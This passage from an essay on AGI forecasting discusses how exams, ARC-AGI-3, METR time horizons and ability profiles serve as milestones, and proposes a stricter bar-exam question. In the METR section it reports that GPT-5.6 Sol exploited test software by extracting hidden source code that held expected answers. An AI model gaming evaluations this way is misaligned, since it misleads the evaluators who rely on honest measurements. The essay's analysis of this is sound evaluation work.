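A pass is strong evidence if q is 5 percent but weak evidence if q is 80 percent, because a system would then probably have passed anyway. A fail greatly lowers the chance that AGI is near in every row, since a system close to AGI should have passed. Exams were therefore better at showing that AGI was not near than at showing that it was.

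Most people who proposed exams seem to have set q far too low, usually without writing it down, because they imagined how a person would pass. Hofstadter and Hovy were more accurate about the Winograd schemas because they considered how a clever engineer might get a machine to pass, which anyone choosing a milestone can also do.

### Real work instead of proxies

The software engineer Steve Newman proposed four criteria for milestones in Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones*. A milestone should be clear and easy to evaluate, indicate a real effect on the economy and society, and directly measure the thing of interest. It should also leave no room for degenerate solutions, which satisfy the wording without the intended ability. For example, a program called Racter "wrote" a published book in 1984, but people were interested in it only because a computer had produced it.

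Newman cited the bar exam as a bad proxy. GPT-4 passed it while lacking the memory and reliable reasoning that practising law requires. His judgement of the exam has held up better than his explanation for the pass, which was that GPT-4 had memorised a huge library of training material. That explanation is too simple, because models also pass exams written after their training.

Newman's alternative was real work, such as fixing the problems that open-source software projects list in public. But he noticed that this milestone is "self-polluting", because the work changes as AI takes it over. Suppose a project has 100 open problems and an AI system fixes the 60 it can. It can fix none of the remaining 40, so its measured success rate drops to zero. Jobs change in the same way, as people move to the parts that AI can't do. One partial remedy, which Newman credits to David Glazer, is to count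 the share of closed problems that AI fixed without help. This share measures the combined effect of all the AI tools in use, some time after the fact, and can't be used to assess a new model.

A fixed collection of past jobs, like the Remote Labor Index, doesn't change when AI improves. But it slowly becomes less typical of the work people still pay for, and its solutions may leak into training data.

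Newman thought only two milestones on his list, excelling at the Putnam and doing the laundry in a stranger's house, met all his criteria. Machines reached Putnam level while the best agent still failed more than half of the index's freelance projects, so the Putnam was a proxy too. Laundry is real work, but it also tests a robot's hands. If AGI means doing intellectual work, it could arrive before a robot can do laundry, so the 95 percent in the calculation would be too high for this milestone.

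### A test that nobody has seen

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, takes the idea of a fresh exam much further. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes it as a set of small turn-based games on a grid, without instructions, so the player has to work out the controls, the rules and even the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols, and at least two of the ten people who tried each game solved it the first time they saw it.

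The designers published 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 private. They designed the private games to differ from the public ones, and also checked that the games differed from each other. Two games were probably too similar if a single program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined.

The score rewards learning quickly. On a level that takes the human baseline h actions and the machine a actions, the machine earns

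S = min(1.15, h/a)²

A machine that needs 100 actions where a person needs 10 therefore earns 1 percent. Later levels count for more.

The designers took these precautions because of what had happened to the two earlier versions, whose private puzzles resembled the public ones. They believe that developers' models had trained on very large numbers of similar puzzles, deliberately or not. When they tested Gemini 3, its reasoning used the benchmark's number codes for colours, though the prompt had not mentioned them. On the second version, o3 scored 3 percent in May 2025, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). By November 2026, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 95.8 percent.

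The third version lasted about six months:

| Date | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

*Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) give the two November scores for the standard setup.

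ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard setup carries forward only the notes a model saves, while the adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, although the scores came from different setups. The fair comparison is 62.7 percent with 7.8 percent, which is still an enormous rise. The choice of setup also changes which of the two November models scores higher.

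The standard setup treats every company's model alike, but the adapted setup is arguably closer to the conditions the human players had, because people don't forget their reasoning after each move.

Keeping the games private probably stopped models from reciting answers to them, but it couldn't stop developers from training on similar games of their own, and outsiders can't check whether they did. It also couldn't stop models from getting better at exploring. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI, but in the adapted setup, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. People were still cheaper, at about $13 per attempt before bonuses, compared with about $340 per game for the 99.9 percent run.

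A score below 1 percent showed that the models of March 2026 could not play the games. It gave hardly any evidence about q, so it did not show that only a system close to AGI could play them. ARC Prize had said at launch that full marks would not prove AGI, and it did not call Astra AGI. It noted that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world. Astra still failed most of the freelance projects.

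### Stricter marking and larger collections

Another way to lower q is to require a system to be right every time. This exposes weaknesses that a single try can hide, as it did with the easy questions in Humanity's First Exam. But very high reliability is hard to measure. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in a note on the limits of its own tests that measuring 99 percent reliability would take about 300 highly varied tasks of each length. A simple calculation gives the same number. A system that fails 1 percent of the time has a 5 percent chance of completing 300 tasks without a failure (0.99³⁰⁰). A perfect record on fewer tasks would be weaker evidence that the true failure rate is below 1 percent.

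The tasks also have to be almost free of mistakes. If 2 percent are broken, even a perfect system will appear to score below 99 percent. The flaws that experts found in physics benchmarks suggest this is a serious obstacle.

Combining many tests makes a result less dependent on any one of them, but it adds less evidence than the number of tests suggests. Suppose a system passes ten exams, each with a q of 80 percent. If the results were independent, ten passes would raise the forecaster's estimate from 10 percent to 38 percent. If one general ability decided all ten, the first pass would raise it to 12 percent and the other nine would add nothing. Benchmark scores rise together, so the correct estimate is probably closer to 12 percent.

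An average can also hide large changes. According to TNW, GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis's index, the same as the model it replaced. It did better on some components, such as long office tasks, and worse on others, such as banking support. The firm released a new version of the index with harder tasks the next day, so forecasters would have to specify which version they meant.

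### The length of a task

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, replaces the pass mark with a scale. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then fits a curve to each model's results. In the notation of METR's technical note, a model's horizon at success rate p is

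h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

where h is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and β is how sharply its success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 4 hours and β is 0.6, the horizon at 80 percent success is only about 24 minutes. A headline figure of four hours does not mean that someone can hand the model four-hour jobs and expect them back finished.

Unlike an exam, a time horizon lets forecasters watch a trend instead of waiting for a single pass. METR estimated in January 2026 that horizons had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 131 days since 2023. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's estimated 4 hours 49 minutes, a horizon of one working month (167 hours) would be 2.7 years away at the slower rate and 1.8 at the faster one.

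Even this scale has an upper limit, because METR needs tasks that the models can't do. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. The 95 percent confidence interval for its time horizon ran from about 5 to 66 hours. METR now calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable, and *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) notes that METR's chart ended with Claude Mythos in May 2026.

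Cheating caused a different problem in June 2026, when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol. The model sometimes exploited the test software, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its estimated horizon depended on how METR counted those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
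| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR considered none of these a robust measurement. A question that asked only whether a model would reach 24 hours by July 2026 would have had no clear answer.

Forecasts based on this scale have also been too cautious. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) recounts that its author's January forecast for the end of the year already looked too low by early March. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* covers only tasks that models can do without writing out their reasoning. The team had predicted from earlier data that such horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028, but in September 2026 they estimated that Astra's was probably 15 to 40 minutes.

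Software tasks are a proxy too. METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer-use tasks than on software tasks. Its tasks are also tidier than most jobs, which involve other people and goals that a program can't score.

### A profile of abilities

Dan Hendrycks, who led the work on MMLU, later tried to define AGI by the breadth of a person's abilities. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) took ten abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence and scored each out of 10. A total of 100 would mean that a system matches a well-educated adult.

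| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The profile explains fairly well how GPT-4 could pass a bar exam and still be far from AGI, since exams draw mostly on the abilities in the first few rows. But Hendrycks and colleagues chose the abilities after GPT-4's strengths and weaknesses were well known, so the low scores don't show that the profile would have helped anyone foresee this gap.

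The total score is less useful than the scores for each ability. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves pointed out that a system could score 90 while unable to retain anything it learned. Reynolds (2025) objected to giving every ability equal weight for this reason in *From Checklists to Clusters*. A forecasting question could instead set a minimum for each ability, as the MMLU condition on Metaculus does for each subject, but one badly designed test could then delay a positive resolution of the whole question.

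Hendrycks and colleagues describe kinds of task and let evaluators use the best tests available at the time. That makes the profile harder to train for than a fixed set of questions, but two careful evaluators could give the same system different totals. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) found that the definition also does not specify whether a system may wait for a person to prompt it. A forecaster would need to know this, because a worker who does nothing until asked is much less useful than one who takes the initiative.

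The ten abilities also come from studying which test scores go together in people, and a machine's abilities may divide up differently.

### Milestones that other abilities depend on

Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, proposed choosing milestones by their causes and effects. Experts list milestones on the way to some large change, such as human-level AI, and then together draw a map with an arrow from each milestone to whatever it makes possible. Cremer and Whittlestone call the milestones that "underpin several others" (*Canaries in Technology Mines*, 2020, an earlier version of the work) "canaries", after the birds miners once used to warn them of bad air.

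Storing new memories might be a canary, or early warning sign. A worker needs that ability to learn a job, keep track of a year-long project and remember what a client said last month, so a map of which capabilities depend on which would have many arrows leading from it. Few arrows would lead from passing a bar exam, because passing makes hardly any other task possible. By this standard, learning a new subject from its textbook and then answering questions without the book is a better milestone than passing an exam, because the system has to retain what it learned.

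A map's usefulness depends on whether its arrows are correct, and the exam record includes some doubtful ones, such as the arrow MITRE in effect drew from hard SAT reading questions to the work of intelligence analysts. A map can also leave out other routes to the same result. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how developers make up for missing memory by giving models very large contexts or search tools. They consider these poor substitutes, but if one became good enough, AI could take over a lot of work without reaching the memory milestone. Experts should therefore record how sure they are of each arrow and what would show that it was wrong.

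### Rewriting "AI passes the bar exam"

"When will AI pass the bar exam?" is a poor forecasting question because it doesn't specify which system, exam or pass mark counts, and it encourages readers to decide for themselves what a pass would mean. A better version pairs a question about the exam with one about legal work, so that the forecast of what a pass will mean also has a date and can be proved wrong.

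| Clause | Reason |
|---|---|
| One general AI system, on sale to the public, takes part. Its developer fixes and publishes the version, settings and surrounding software by 30 June 2027. | GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 or 99.9 percent depending on the setup. |
| The system takes the full July 2027 bar exam, in the form that most American states then use, with web search switched off. | New questions make it unnecessary to search the training data for old ones. |
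| Official graders mark its written answers without knowing that a machine wrote them. | The lawyers who marked GPT-4's essays reported no training as bar examiners. |
| It takes the exam three times, and its lowest score is at least the median for first-time candidates who pass. | GPT-4's score was at the 90th percentile of one group and below the middle of another. |
| It then handles 300 pieces of work from law firms' unpublished 2025 files. Junior lawyers handle the same ones. | Old files keep the mix of work fixed as jobs change. |
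| Actors play the clients, and reveal some facts only if asked. | Patients left out symptoms that exam questions would have supplied. |
| Senior lawyers, who don't know who did the work, accept the system's at least as often as the junior lawyers', and find no invented citations. | Passing the bar does not measure the risk of made-up cases. |
| Looking up the answers or exploiting the test software counts as a failure. | GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ranged from 11 to over 270 hours without such a rule. |
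| Three named judges with no ties to AI companies decide by 31 December 2027. If nobody has run the test, the question closes as "not tested". | The Loebner Prize question closed as "ambiguous", and a missing test is not a failed one. |

The first four clauses determine how the exam question resolves. Current models would probably pass, so the more interesting forecast is the probability that a system that passes the exam also meets the standard for legal work. Someone who thinks the exam shows readiness for practice might put this at 90 percent, while a forecaster who remembers the medical experiment might say 20. By the end of 2027, the result would favor one of these estimates much more than the other.

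The test would still have weaknesses. Actors are not real clients, and 300 files would take up a lot of lawyers' time. A test of that size would have about a 95 percent chance of catching a system that invented a citation in 1 percent of its files, but it could easily miss a rarer fault. Two equally good groups could also differ by several percentage points by chance, so the organisers might decide beforehand to allow a small shortfall.

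Before the exam, the organisers would publish a statement like this one:

Passing the exam would show that the system knows a good deal of American law and can apply it to facts an examiner has set out, but not that it is ready to advise clients. Meeting the standard for legal work as well would show that it can do these kinds of work about as well as a junior lawyer, when someone hands them over one at a time. Even then, we would not know whether the system could run a case for a year or learn an unfamiliar field, or how many lawyers firms will employ.

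Forecasters who want to draw conclusions about AGI would add two estimates of their own, the chance that a system passes if AGI is near and the chance that it passes if AGI isn't. For the exam alone, these might be 98 and 97 percent, in which case a pass would leave a 10 percent belief that AGI is near at about 10 percent. For the exam and the legal work together, the estimates might be 95 and 60 percent, and a pass would raise that belief to about 15 percent. Both pairs are guesses. But a forecaster who published them in advance and later announced that AGI had arrived because a machine had passed would have to explain why the 60 percent estimate was too high.
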